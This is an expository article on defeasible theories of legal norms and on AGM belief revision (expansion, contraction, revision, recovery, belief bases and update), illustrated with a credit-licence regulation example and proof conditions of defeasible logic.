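# Expansion, Contraction and Revision of Defeasible Theories of Norms

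## Defeasible theories of norms and how they reach conclusions

A defeasible theory of norms is a formal model of a body of rules, such as a statute or a set of regulations, whose conclusions about what people must or may do are provisional. A rule yields its conclusion when its conditions hold, unless an exception or a stronger rule blocks it. For example, someone who knows that a trader has a credit licence can conclude that the trader may lend, but may have to withdraw that conclusion on learning that the trader is insolvent, even though the law has not changed and the licence is genuine. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible because further information can defeat its conclusions.

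Bodies of norms also change. Legislatures enact, amend and repeal laws, and lawyers argue over which of two rules prevails. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the best-known account of rational change in 1985. It is usually called AGM, after their initials, and covers adding a belief (expansion), giving one up (contraction), and accepting a belief that clashes with earlier ones (revision). They built it for classical logic, where adding premises never removes a conclusion. In defeasible theories, conclusions can disappear even when the rules stay the same, so applying AGM to them takes some care and requires an exact account of how they reach conclusions.

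### Why rules with exceptions

The first formal models of legal reasoning treated the law as a deductive system in which the decision follows logically from the norms and the facts of the case. One of the two objections that the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor raises in *Argumentation in AI and law* is that classical logic treats "if A then B" as equivalent to "if not B then not A". A norm under which culpable harm creates a duty to compensate does not work in reverse, because the absence of a duty cannot cause there to have been no harm.

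The more serious complaint is that deduction is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises S₀ still follows from any larger set S₀ ∪ S₁. Legal conclusions, however, may have to be withdrawn when new facts are added. Proof of the criminal act and the guilty mind supports punishment until self-defence comes to light. A driver doing 80 kph in a 50 kph zone is subject to a fine of 100 euros, but perhaps not if the driver was taking a badly injured passenger to hospital.

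Writing every exception into the rule preserves deduction. Given a rule A → C and an exception B, the drafter replaces the rule with A ∧ ¬B → C. Alchourrón held up this kind of axiomatised law as an ideal for legislators and scholars. Sartor (2018), in *Defeasibility in Law*, doubts that it would be useful even if someone could achieve it. Each rule would grow long with exceptions, every new exception would mean rewording old rules, and the law could no longer deliver provisional results during an inquiry. The last objection seems the strongest, because under A ∧ ¬B → C a claimant must establish that no exception applies before getting any result, whereas in an ordinary tort case the defendant must prove incapacity.

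Some evidence suggests that people read legal conditionals as defeasible. Sartor reports experiments by Gazzo Castañeda and Knauff (2016) in which most participants concluded that a killer should be punished for manslaughter, then withdrew that conclusion when told that a psychological disorder had left the killer unable to control his actions. Lawyers were better than laypeople at withdrawing it for exceptions the law recognises.

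On Sartor's account, defeasibility and revision are two ways of handling a case that doesn't fit a rule. Someone who revises the rule treats it as a universal law that the case has falsified, and replaces it, whereas someone who reasons defeasibly keeps the rule and accepts that something else limits it in this case. Defeasible reasoning makes revision less urgent, but revision is still needed because legislatures repeal norms and newer norms supersede older ones.

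### Norms, obligations and facts

In the speeding example, the norm is the general rule that whoever exceeds the limit by more than 20 kph is subject to a fine of 100 euros. The relevant fact is that Lisa drove at 80 kph, and the resulting obligation is for her to pay 100 euros. The norm was in force before Lisa drove and would be in force even if nobody ever sped. Her obligation exists only because the norm applied to what she did and no exception blocked it.

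Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, build this separation into their formalism. A legal norm is a rule of the form φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ ψ, and ψ is obligatory exactly when the theory justifies ψ. Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, similarly want a logic of conditional norms that does not presume that directives are true or false. A speed limit, for example, can be in force, but it isn't true or false in the way that the statement "Lisa drove at 80 kph" is.

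Some conclusions are intermediate steps between brute facts and obligations. In *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms*, Pigozzi and van der Torre distinguish constitutive norms, which derive institutional facts from brute facts, from regulative norms, which derive obligations and permissions from institutional facts. Being banned from a trade is an institutional fact, since it follows from one rule and is a condition of another.

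These distinctions matter when someone wants to remove a permission. Repealing the norm behind it would work, but so might a new fact or a different priority between two norms, and each changes the legal system in a quite different way.

### The parts of a defeasible theory

Donald Nute introduced defeasible logic in the late 1980s. *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, by Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, and *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, by Maher, present its standard form. A defeasible theory is a triple D = (F, R, >). It is built from literals, which are atomic propositions such as *insolvent* and their negations, such as ¬*insolvent*. The symbol ∼ gives the opposite of a literal, so ∼p is ¬p and ∼¬p is p.

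- F is a finite set of **facts**, literals that nobody disputes in the case at hand.
- R is a finite set of rules, of three kinds. A **strict rule** A → B works as in classical logic: if A is beyond dispute, so is B ("emus are birds"). A **defeasible rule** A ⇒ B supports B unless contrary evidence prevails ("birds typically fly"). A **defeater** A ⇝ B can never establish B and serves only to block ∼B.
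- The **superiority relation** > holds between rules. If r > s and both rules apply, r prevails. The relation contains no cycles, and it has an effect only between rules with opposite conclusions.

Defeaters are the least familiar part of a defeasible theory. Maher's example is the rule that a heavy animal might not be able to fly. Heaviness is too weak a reason to conclude that the animal doesn't fly, but it is enough to withhold the conclusion that it does.

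*Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) represents legal norms as rules and the evidence in a case as facts. It takes the priorities between rules from the principles that lawyers have long used to settle conflicts between norms. Under *lex superior*, the norm from the higher source prevails, as when federal law prevails over state law. Under *lex posterior*, the later norm prevails. Under *lex specialis*, a norm for specific circumstances prevails over a more general one. A legislator can also enact that one norm prevails over another.

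Sartor adds textual clues, such as the habit of reading a norm with a negative conclusion as overriding earlier norms with the corresponding positive one. Sartor also notes that lawyers argue about priorities, often from the values that the norms promote. The triple (F, R, >) contains only the outcome of that argument. When an older specific norm conflicts with a newer general one, somebody therefore has to choose between *lex specialis* and *lex posterior* before the logic can be applied.

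### Proving a conclusion and refuting it

A proof in defeasible logic is a finite sequence of tagged literals. The tagged literal +Δp means that p follows from facts and strict rules alone, and −Δp means that it demonstrably does not. Similarly, +∂p means that p is defeasibly provable, and −∂p means that it demonstrably is not.

Write A(r) for the conditions of a rule r, R[p] for all rules with conclusion p, and Rsd[p] for the strict and defeasible ones among them, leaving out defeaters. In the version that Antoniou and colleagues and Maher share, the condition for +∂ is this:

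```
+∂p may enter a proof if either
(1)  +Δp is already in the proof, or
(2)  (2.1) some r in Rsd[p] has +∂a in the proof for every a in A(r), and
     (2.2) −Δ∼p is in the proof, and
     (2.3) for every s in R[∼p], either
           (2.3.1) −∂a is in the proof for some a in A(s), or
           (2.3.2) some t in Rsd[p] has t > s,
                   with +∂a in the proof for every a in A(t).
```

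Unless p is already strictly provable, a defeasible proof of p needs an applicable rule for p, meaning one whose conditions have all been proved. The opposite of p must not be strictly provable. Every rule against p must either be inapplicable, because at least one of its conditions demonstrably fails, or be weaker than an applicable rule for p.

The rule t that beats an attacker need not be the rule r that supports p in the first place. Rules for p work as a team against the rules for ∼p. A platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which are two reasons to class it as a mammal; it lays eggs and has a bill, which are two reasons not to. Suppose that the monotreme rule beats the egg rule and the fur rule beats the bill rule. No single rule beats both opponents, but each opponent loses to something, so the platypus comes out a mammal. (In the version of Di Florio and colleagues the counterattacking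 rule t may also be a defeater. Nothing below depends on this.)

The condition for −∂ turns the one for +∂ inside out, so that each way of proving p has to fail demonstrably:

```
−∂p may enter a proof if
(1)  −Δp is in the proof, and
(2)  (2.1) every r in Rsd[p] has −∂a in the proof for some a in A(r), or
     (2.2) +Δ∼p is in the proof, or
     (2.3) some s in R[∼p] has +∂a in the proof for every a in A(s),
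           and every t in Rsd[p] either has −∂a in the proof
           for some a in A(t), or is not superior to s.
```

p is not defeasibly provable because no rule for it applies, its opposite is strictly provable, or an applicable rule against it is not defeated.

−∂p means that the logic can show that p is not defeasibly provable. This does not establish ∼p, just as failing to show that lending is permitted does not prove that it is forbidden. It also requires more than the absence of a proof of p. If a theory's only rule is p ⇒ p, there is no way to prove p, but refuting p would first require refuting the rule's condition, which is also p, so the logic yields neither +∂p nor −∂p. Antoniou and colleagues trace such gaps to loops. No theory can yield both +∂p and −∂p.

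### The credit-licence example

Di Florio and colleagues illustrate their work with a small piece of financial regulation, which has five defeasible rules.

| Rule | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | ⇒ ¬creditActivity | Credit activity is forbidden. |
| s2 | creditLicence ⇒ creditActivity | A licence holder may engage in it. |
| s3 | actsForPrincipal, principalLicence ⇒ creditActivity | So may someone acting for a principal who holds a licence. |
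| s4 | banned ⇒ ¬creditActivity | A banned person may not. |
| s5 | insolvent ⇒ banned | An insolvent person is banned. |

The priorities are s2 > s1, s3 > s1, s4 > s2 and s4 > s3. The first two look like *lex specialis*, since s1 covers everybody and s2 and s3 cover particular groups. Banned people are not a subclass of licence holders, so the other two priorities fit better with an explicit choice by the legislator, or with the practice of letting negative norms override positive ones.

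The theory has no strict rules or defeaters, and no rule concludes a fact or the negation of a fact. Di Florio and colleagues call such a theory an argumentation theory. These restrictions simplify the proofs because clause (2.2) of the condition for +∂ holds automatically for anything a rule can conclude, which leaves only conflicts between defeasible rules to check.

Suppose the set of facts F is empty. No rule has *creditLicence* as its conclusion, so −∂creditLicence follows, and the same holds for *actsForPrincipal*, *principalLicence* and *insolvent*. The only rule for *banned* is s5, which is inapplicable because it requires *insolvent*, so we get −∂banned. Rule s1 applies because it has no conditions, and the rules against it, s2 and s3, are both inapplicable. Hence we get +∂¬creditActivity and −∂creditActivity, which means that credit activity is forbidden.

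Suppose there is a credit licence, so F = {creditLicence}. Rule s2 now applies, and two rules oppose it. Rule s1 applies but loses to s2. Rule s4 would beat s2, but it does not apply because *insolvent* still cannot be proved, and so neither can *banned*. This gives +∂creditActivity. It also gives −∂¬creditActivity, because s2 applies against ¬creditActivity and neither s1 nor s4 can defeat it. Credit activity is therefore permitted.

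Suppose a person has a credit licence but is insolvent, so F = {creditLicence, insolvent}. Rule s5 applies and nothing opposes it, so +∂banned follows, which makes s4 applicable. Of the two rules that oppose s4, s2 applies but is weaker, and s3 does not apply because the person is nobody's agent. Therefore +∂¬creditActivity and −∂creditActivity hold, and credit activity is forbidden again even though the licence is still a fact.

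The conclusion has reversed twice, although R and > did not change. The logic is non-monotonic, meaning that adding premises can remove conclusions. A person who is insolvent and has no licence falls under two rules with the same result, s1 and s4, so removing either one alone would leave the prohibition in place.

If a justified conclusion is an obligation, then +∂creditActivity puts every licence holder under a duty to lend, which is absurd, and Di Florio and colleagues describe s2 as a permission. Their treatment of permission as the dual of obligation can avoid this problem. Credit activity is then permitted when ¬creditActivity is not provable, and in the second case it is demonstrably not provable. A richer language can express permissions directly. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) adds explicit permissive norms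 that work as exceptions to opposite obligations, and s2 looks like such a norm to a lawyer. For the credit example, it is enough to read *creditActivity* as "permitted" and ¬*creditActivity* as "forbidden".

### When no priority decides

Suppose the legislator had forgotten to rank s4 above s2. Both rules apply to the licensed but insolvent trader, and neither defeats the other, so s4 blocks the permission and s2 blocks the prohibition. The theory yields −∂creditActivity and −∂¬creditActivity.

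In this situation, a sceptical logic draws neither conclusion, while a credulous one, as Governatori and colleagues describe it, explores the two branches of the conflict independently. Maher points out that in default logic, an older non-monotonic system, given one default for a and another for ¬a, either may be applied, whereas in defeasible logic the rules ⇒ a and ⇒ ¬a block each other.

Scepticism suits a logic that is supposed to report what the norms settle, but a court must also decide cases they leave unsettled. If the priority is forgotten, the insolvent trader may carry on lending when anything not provably forbidden counts as permitted, but not when permission must be explicit. Sartor holds that when arguments about the law are deadlocked, the judge should resolve the conflict by giving one of them priority. This adds a pair to the superiority relation, which is itself a change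 to the theory.

### What it costs to compute everything

The extension of a theory is everything it proves together with everything it demonstrably fails to prove. For the licensed and insolvent trader, with the original priorities, the defeasible part consists of two sets:

- +∂ = {creditLicence, insolvent, banned, ¬creditActivity}
- −∂ = {creditActivity, actsForPrincipal, principalLicence}

Maher proved that the whole extension of a propositional theory can be computed in time O(N), where N is the number of symbols in the theory. Di Florio and colleagues cite this result only as "polynomial", which is true but weaker. The algorithm first rewrites the theory without defeaters or priorities, which enlarges it by at most a constant factor. When it then proves a literal p, it removes p from the conditions of every rule, and when it refutes p, it deletes every rule that has p as a condition.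 Leaving the rewriting step aside, if the only fact is a licence, the algorithm would remove the only condition from s2. It would also refute *insolvent* and delete s5. With s5 gone, it would refute *banned* and delete s4. The algorithm removes each occurrence of a literal at most once, so its running time is linear.

Most non-monotonic logics need far more computation. Sceptical inference in default logic is co-NP-hard even for very restricted theories, which in practice means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst cases. Maher attributes the difference partly to the fact that conflict in defeasible logic is local, because settling p requires checking only the rules for p and for ∼p, and that set never changes during the computation. Governatori and colleagues found that their deontic version, which adds machinery for permissions, is also linear.

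The bound depends on the theory being propositional. A rule with variables, such as "whoever is insolvent is banned", stands for all its instances, one for each person in the domain, and N is the number of symbols once all the instances are written out. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) presents a variant of the logic with the same linear complexity for propositional theories and exponential complexity for arbitrary ones. Even so, Antoniou and colleagues could already cite an implementation, Deimos, that answered queries over hundreds of thousands of defeasible rules.

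## Expansion, contraction and revision in classical logic

The AGM theory of belief change began partly as a theory about statutes. In *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) asked what remains of a code when a legislature rejects something that the code implies. They found that several codes may remain, and that logic alone gives no reason to prefer one. The general theory they published with Gärdenfors four years later has the same problem.

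### What remains of a code

A code might contain one regulation under which every registered dealer counts as a licence holder and another under which every licence holder may lend. Together they imply that every registered dealer may lend, which neither implies alone. A legislature that rejects this consequence means to reject whatever in the code implies it and keep the rest. Alchourrón and Makinson call this *derogation*. The legislature can keep either regulation but not both, and rejecting the consequence does not determine which one to remove. Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin had already pointed out this difficulty, and they returned to it in Hilpinen's collection *New Studies in Deontic Logic* (1981), where the paper on hierarchies also appeared.

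Let A be the code and y the rejected proposition. A *remainder* is a subset of A that does not imply y, but would imply it if any other regulation from A were added. For finite codes, Alchourrón and Makinson proved that there is exactly one remainder if and only if every set of regulations that implies y includes a regulation that implies y on its own. The legislature then only has to repeal the regulations that do so. But regulations often produce their effects only in combination, so the condition easily fails.

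Derogation can also remove more than striking out a text does. In the credit example, s1 would still forbid an unlicensed insolvent person to lend if s4 were struck out, so derogating that prohibition means dealing with both rules. Alchourrón and Makinson call striking out a text *abrogation*, a word that has another meaning in writing on repeal. They add that legislators who amend a law sometimes leave it unclear which kind of deletion they intend.

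The choice between remainders may fall to a judge. If all of them support the same verdict, the judge can decide the case and "leave that problem to the next judge". Otherwise the judge has to rank the regulations, perhaps by principles such as *lex superior*. The judge can compare regulations two at a time, without having to compare whole codes.

Alchourrón and Makinson then extend the ranking of regulations to sets of regulations. They assume that a set is no more secure than its weakest members. A non-empty set C is strictly more exposed than a set B when every regulation in B ranks above some regulation in C. For any remainder, some ordering of the regulations makes every other remainder more exposed, so a judge who starts with no ordering can always reach a unique answer.

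A judge who must respect an existing ordering may be unable to choose which regulations to keep. Suppose a₁ and a₂ contradict each other, a₀ is compatible with both, and the ranking is a₀ < a₁ < a₂. Removing the contradiction leaves either {a₀, a₁} or {a₀, a₂}. Both sets have a₀ as their weakest member, so neither is strictly more exposed, although one would expect {a₀, a₂} to be preferred because a₂ outranks a₁. This looks like a defect in how the sets are compared, because a low-ranking regulation that plays no part in the conflict shouldn't prevent the judge from resolving it.

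The same ordering can resolve contradictions without removing any regulations. A verdict holds if some set of regulations implies it and every set that implies the opposite is strictly more exposed. For finite inconsistent codes, Alchourrón and Makinson showed that this method is exactly as powerful as derogating the contradiction and selecting a remainder. The method resembles the use of a superiority relation in a defeasible theory, where the losing rule also stays in force.

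### Three operations on a belief set

Gärdenfors came to the subject from the study of conditional sentences. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) combined Gärdenfors's general postulates with the work on remainders. The account below follows the standard presentation in Sven Ove Hansson's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

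Cn(X) is the set of all sentences that follow logically from a set of sentences X. A *belief set* K contains all its own consequences, so K = Cn(K). Because nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what a person is committed to believing. That reading also suits a code of norms, because its drafters are answerable for what its provisions jointly imply.

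- **Expansion**, K + p, adds p and removes nothing. It has an exact definition: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). If K already contains ¬p, the result is inconsistent and contains every sentence of the language.
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, gives up p, along with as much else as is needed for p no longer to follow.
- **Revision**, K * p, adds p and gives up whatever stands in the way of consistency.

Contraction and revision have no such formula, because the same K and p usually allow several outcomes. AGM instead gives postulates that any rational outcome should satisfy. In each table, the first six postulates are basic and the last two are supplementary.

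| Contraction | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | If p is not a logical truth, p ∉ K ÷ p | The belief really goes. |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p ⊆ K | Giving up a belief adds no new ones. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K | Giving up what one doesn't believe changes nothing. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ÷ p = K ÷ q | The wording of p makes no difference. |
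| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p | Adding p back restores everything lost. |
| Conjunctive overlap | (K ÷ p) ∩ (K ÷ q) ⊆ K ÷ (p ∧ q) | What survives giving up p, and also survives giving up q, survives giving up "p and q". |
| Conjunctive inclusion | If p ∉ K ÷ (p ∧ q), then K ÷ (p ∧ q) ⊆ K ÷ p | If giving up "p and q" costs p, it costs everything that giving up p would cost. |

| Revision | Condition | In words |
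|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The new belief gets in. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | Revision adds nothing that plain expansion would not add. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | Without a conflict, revision is just expansion. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | Revision never creates a contradiction out of a consistent p. |
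| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | The wording of p makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Revising by "p and q" gives at most what revising by p and then adding q gives. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) | If q fits with K * p, it gives at least that much too. |

Inclusion for contraction seems obvious in classical logic because removing premises never adds conclusions. It is no longer obvious when conclusions are defeasible, since removing the fact of insolvency in the credit example restores the permission to lend.

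The success postulate is more contentious for revision, because it requires a person to accept any input, however incredible. Hansson describes models that drop this requirement, including Makinson's screened revision, which rejects any input that contradicts a protected core of beliefs.

The list headed *AGM Postulates* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a weaker consistency postulate, which allows K * p to be inconsistent if K already was. The version in the table requires K * p to be consistent whenever p is, even if K is inconsistent.

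### From contraction to revision and back

Levi's work in the 1970s suggested that revision needs no separate machinery. To accept p, first give up ¬p, then add p:

**Levi identity:** K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

William Harper's work from the same decade supplied the converse. To find out what would remain after giving up p, imagine coming to believe ¬p and keep only the original beliefs that would survive:

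**Harper identity:** K ÷ p = K ∩ (K * ¬p)

If a contraction satisfies the six basic postulates, using the Levi identity to define a revision from it and then the Harper identity to define a contraction from that revision gives back the original contraction. The proof uses recovery. Suppose a belief q from K is also in K * ¬p, which by the Levi identity is (K ÷ p) + ¬p. Then K ÷ p must contain ¬p → q. By recovery, (K ÷ p) + p also contains q, so K ÷ p contains p → q as well. Since q follows from these two conditionals, K ÷ p contains q. The contraction defined by the Harper identity therefore has no beliefs that K ÷ p lacks, and it keeps all of K ÷ p because K ÷ p is a subset of both K and K * ¬p.

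If contractions need not satisfy recovery, several of them can produce the same revision. Applying the Harper identity to that revision yields only the largest of them, which satisfies recovery. The dispute over recovery therefore does not matter for revision, but it does matter when a legislature repeals a norm without enacting its opposite.

### Partial meet contraction

The construction in the 1985 paper starts from remainders. For example, the sentences *licensed* and *licensed → permitted* together imply *permitted*, where the arrow is the "if … then" of classical logic. The task is to give up *permitted*.

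1. List the maximal subsets that do not imply *permitted*. There are two, {*licensed*} and {*licensed → permitted*}.
2. Apply a *selection function*, which picks out the remainder or remainders most worth keeping. It must pick at least one.
3. Keep only what the selected remainders have in common.

If someone has seen the licence in a public register but doubts the rule, the function selects {*licensed*}. If they trust the rule but suspect that the licence is forged, it selects {*licensed → permitted*}. If neither set seems better, it selects both, and nothing remains because they have no sentence in common. A sceptical defeasible logic is similarly cautious.

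AGM applies the same three steps to the whole belief set K = Cn({*licensed*, *licensed → permitted*}), and more survives. K contains *permitted → licensed* because it contains *licensed*. If the language has no other atomic sentences, the two remainders are Cn({*licensed*}) and Cn({*licensed ↔ permitted*}). Their intersection is Cn({*permitted → licensed*}), so this conditional survives even a tie, although nobody asserted it.

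*Maxichoice* contraction minimises losses by always selecting a single remainder, but it gives odd results when used for revision. Suppose K implies neither that the trader is insolvent nor that the trader is solvent. Because K contains *permitted*, it also contains "permitted or insolvent" and "permitted or not insolvent". These jointly imply *permitted*, so no remainder contains both, but each remainder, being maximal, contains one of them. Revising K by "not permitted" through the Levi identity therefore produces a theory that either implies that the trader is insolvent or implies that the trader is solvent, without any evidence either way.

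*Full meet* contraction, which always selects every remainder, has the opposite problem of removing too much. Revising the same K by "not permitted" then leaves only the consequences of "not permitted", so the information about the licence is lost. Partial meet contraction covers everything between these extremes.

Alchourrón and colleagues proved a representation theorem: an operation on a belief set satisfies the six basic contraction postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction for some selection function. It also satisfies the two supplementary postulates if and only if the selection function always picks the best remainders under a transitive ranking. Anyone who accepts the postulates can therefore work with selections and intersections without losing generality. The theorem does not determine whether to give up the licence or the rule.

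Gärdenfors proposed deriving that decision from *epistemic entrenchment*, a ranking of sentences by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. A belief q survives contraction by p exactly when p is less entrenched than "p or q" (leaving aside the case where p is a logical truth). This yields the same operations as a transitive ranking of remainders. Almeida and Casals (2026) complain in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM offers limited guidance on where such rankings should come from. Law is better placed than most fields because it has at least rough principles for ranking norms.

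### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is supposed to prevent needless losses. For example, a person who stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it, seems to end up where she started. In Hansson's best-known counterexample, a reader believes a book's claim that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source reports that Cleopatra had a child. By recovery, the reader must again believe that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

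This happens because K is closed under logical consequence. Since K contains "she had a son", it also contains "if she had a child, she had a son". That conditional can never help to prove that she had a child, because in classical logic, if adding r → q to a set makes it imply r, the set already implied r. An operation that gives up as little as possible therefore keeps the conditional. When the belief that she had a child is added back, the two together imply that she had a son.

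Recovery can restore a belief even when the new information does not support it. In another of Hansson's cases, someone gives up the belief that George is a criminal, and with it the belief that he is a mass murderer. If that person then learns that George is a shoplifter, it follows that George is a criminal, and recovery brings back the belief that he is a mass murderer.

The credit example has the same problem. Suppose the licence looks forged, so the contraction by *permitted* keeps *licensed ↔ permitted* and drops *licensed*. We then learn that the trader is acting for a licensed principal and so may lend. Adding *permitted* to the belief set brings back *licensed*.

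One defence of the postulate is that such stories misdescribe what people give up. *Recovery recovered* argues that when people name a belief to discard, they often mean more than the named proposition, and the conversation makes this clear. The reader of the novel is really discarding everything learned from it. A reviewer of the paper suggested that the context may show that we should drop a belief together with whatever depended on it, given how the beliefs were justified. This describes the Cleopatra case well, but the postulate then holds because somebody has already worked out what else to contract by, which is a large part of what a theory of contraction was meant to explain.

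Others have tried to do without the recovery postulate. Fermé (1998), in *On the Logic of Theory Change: Contraction without Recovery*, constructed operations that violate it. A substitute called *core-retainment* lets contraction remove a sentence only if that sentence contributes in some way to K implying p. For belief sets, core-retainment implies recovery, although it looks weaker.

Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's *severe withdrawal* avoids recovery but has a serious drawback. For any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them also removes the other. Hansson's example is a scholar who believes that her car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She ought to be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Hansson regards the search for a plausible contraction of belief sets without recovery as still open.

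### Belief sets and belief bases

A *belief base* contains only the sentences that somebody holds independently of their other beliefs. Any other belief is derived from the base and is lost when the sentences supporting it are removed. Partial meet contraction also works on bases, but recovery fails. In the case of the suspect licence, contracting the base by *permitted* leaves only *licensed → permitted*, and adding *permitted* back does not restore the belief that there is a licence.

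Two bases can have the same consequences and still respond differently to change. For example, {*licensed*, *permitted*} and {*licensed*, *licensed → permitted*} generate the same belief set. If the trader turns out not to be licensed, *permitted* survives in the first base, where it is listed separately, but loses its support in the second, where it was derived from *licensed*. Defenders of belief sets can reproduce the difference by giving the two cases different selection functions, but those functions must then encode which beliefs support which, information that is explicit in a base.

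Bases also make it possible to work with contradictory codes. Classical logic has only one inconsistent belief set, the whole language, so once K contains a contradiction, one can no longer recover from it what the code contained. Different bases remain distinct even when they are inconsistent, and one can restore consistency by removing particular sentences. This also allows revision in the reverse order, adding p first and then removing ¬p.

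For bases, a postulate called *relevance* is meant to prevent unnecessary removals, as recovery was. It requires that if contraction by p removes a sentence q, some set between the contracted base and the original one does not imply p but would imply it if q were added. A more general method, *kernel contraction*, finds every minimal set of sentences that implies p and removes at least one sentence from each. Alchourrón and Makinson had come close to this in 1981, when they observed that what a remainder leaves out is always a minimal set containing something from every part of the code that implies y. Their codes were in effect already bases, because a code is a list of enacted provisions, and its consequences are not further provisions.

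There are also practical reasons. Belief sets are normally infinite, while a base can be finite. Almeida and Casals note that AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete, and so intractable in the worst case.

When bases are used, the result of a change depends on how the base is worded. Suppose a single provision allows dealers to lend and to take deposits. Giving up "dealers may take deposits" removes the whole provision, including the permission to lend. If the legislature had enacted two separate provisions, the permission to lend would survive. A lawyer may find this acceptable, since what a repeal removes often depends on how the text is divided. But it also means that a purely editorial redrafting can change the effect of a later repeal.

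### Revision and update

AGM treats new information as better information about an unchanged situation. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, distinguished this from what they called *update*, where the situation itself has changed. Hansson illustrates the difference with a table that holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If we learn that there is a book on the table, we should conclude that there is no magazine. If we learn instead that somebody has just put a book there, we should conclude nothing about the magazine, which may already have been there.

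The same thing happens with licences. Suppose exactly one of two partners, Ann and Ben, held a licence on Monday. If the register shows that Ann held it, then Ben did not. If the regulator instead grants Ann a licence on Tuesday, Ben may well have held the Monday licence and may still hold it. Revision is the wrong operation for the Tuesday grant, because vacuity adds the new belief to the old ones, which rules Ben out as a holder.

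Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed attaching times to sentences. The original belief becomes "exactly one of them is licensed, on Monday". Adding "Ann is licensed, on Monday" then implies that Ben is not licensed on Monday, but adding "Ann is licensed, on Tuesday" does not. According to *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994), their notion of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit where it applies.

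The distinction can determine whether a court finds past conduct lawful. If the trader's licence was forged, the court revises its view of the whole period and finds that every loan was made without permission. If the regulator instead withdrew a genuine licence last week, the earlier loans remain lawful. In both cases the court stops believing that the trader is licensed today, and a belief set without dates does not record the difference.

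## What the three operations mean for a defeasible theory

In the credit theory, insolvency defeats a licence holder's permission to lend without changing the rules. Before applying AGM's three operations, we therefore have to decide which events count as changes to the theory.

### New facts under fixed rules

In *Revising non-monotonic theories with sufficient and necessary conditions*, Olivieri, Cristani and colleagues (2024) treat the rules and priorities as the fixed part of a theory and the facts as its input. The credit theory then works like a function that takes facts about a trader and returns a verdict. Adding *insolvent* changes the verdict without changing the function. Deleting s4 changes the function, and so changes the verdict for every banned licence holder, including those who get a licence later.

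Other authors define a change to a theory differently. Antoniou and Williams, in *Revising default theories*, call default logic static because it doesn't reason about changes, and observe that its non-monotonic behaviour appears when someone changes a default theory. A default theory includes its facts, so in their usage adding a fact changes the theory. Governatori and colleagues classify a change of facts as an update. That classification fits a trader who has just become insolvent better than one who was already insolvent and hid it, because only the first trader's circumstances have changed.

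Makinson and Gärdenfors (1991) connected defeasible inference with belief revision. Given a fixed belief set K of background expectations, q follows defeasibly from p exactly when q ∈ K * p, that is, when someone with those expectations would believe q after revising by p. Such inference is non-monotonic because revising by "p and r" can remove expectations that survived revision by p alone, and q may have depended on them.

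Because K stays fixed, the translation describes only how one body of expectations responds to different inputs, which corresponds to applying the same rules to different facts. It gives a legislature no method for changing the rules.

The other limit is that the AGM postulates become conditions on defeasible inference, and the credit theory violates one of them. Given a licence, the theory proves *creditActivity* but does not prove ¬*insolvent*. Subexpansion then requires that a licence and insolvency together still yield *creditActivity*, but they yield ¬*creditActivity*. To satisfy the postulate, the theory would have to prove from the licence alone that the trader is solvent. Defeasible logic instead permits the lending because nobody has shown insolvency, without concluding anything about the trader's finances.

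### Revising by adding information

If defeasible inference can already cope with conflicting information, perhaps it can also handle revision on its own. In *Declarative Representation of Revision Strategies*, Brewka aims for "a complete trivialization of the revision problem", in which one revises a theory by adding the new information and leaving everything else to non-monotonic inference.

For this to work, the theory must also contain information about what to trust. Every formula in Brewka's system has a name, and other formulas can refer to it by that name. The formula d₁ < d₂ means that if d₁ and d₂ conflict, d₂ should go. In one example, Peter reports p at time 10 and John reports ¬p at time 11. The person who hears them prefers newer reports to older ones, but cares even more about the reliability of the source, and considers Peter more reliable. The theory contains both reports,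 their times and sources, a rule for each preference, and a formula that ranks the reliability rule above the recency rule. It reaches a verdict in three steps:

1. Form every maximal consistent selection of formulas. There are 14. Each omits one of the two reports, and also one of seven formulas that together rank the reports in opposite ways.
2. All 14 selections contain the formula that ranks reliability above recency. Only two of them respect it, and both omit the recency rule for this pair of reports.
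3. Both remaining selections imply that Peter's report outranks John's. Discard the one that keeps John's report, which leaves p accepted.

The two preferences resemble *lex posterior* and *lex superior*. In the triple (F, R, >), somebody has to settle a clash between such principles before reasoning can begin, whereas Brewka's theory derives the ranking. The step-by-step method also handles formulas that undermine themselves. Suppose d₁ ranks d₂ above d₁, and d₂ ranks d₁ above d₂. Accepting either formula means preferring the other, so the method accepts only that one of them outranks the other, without determining which.

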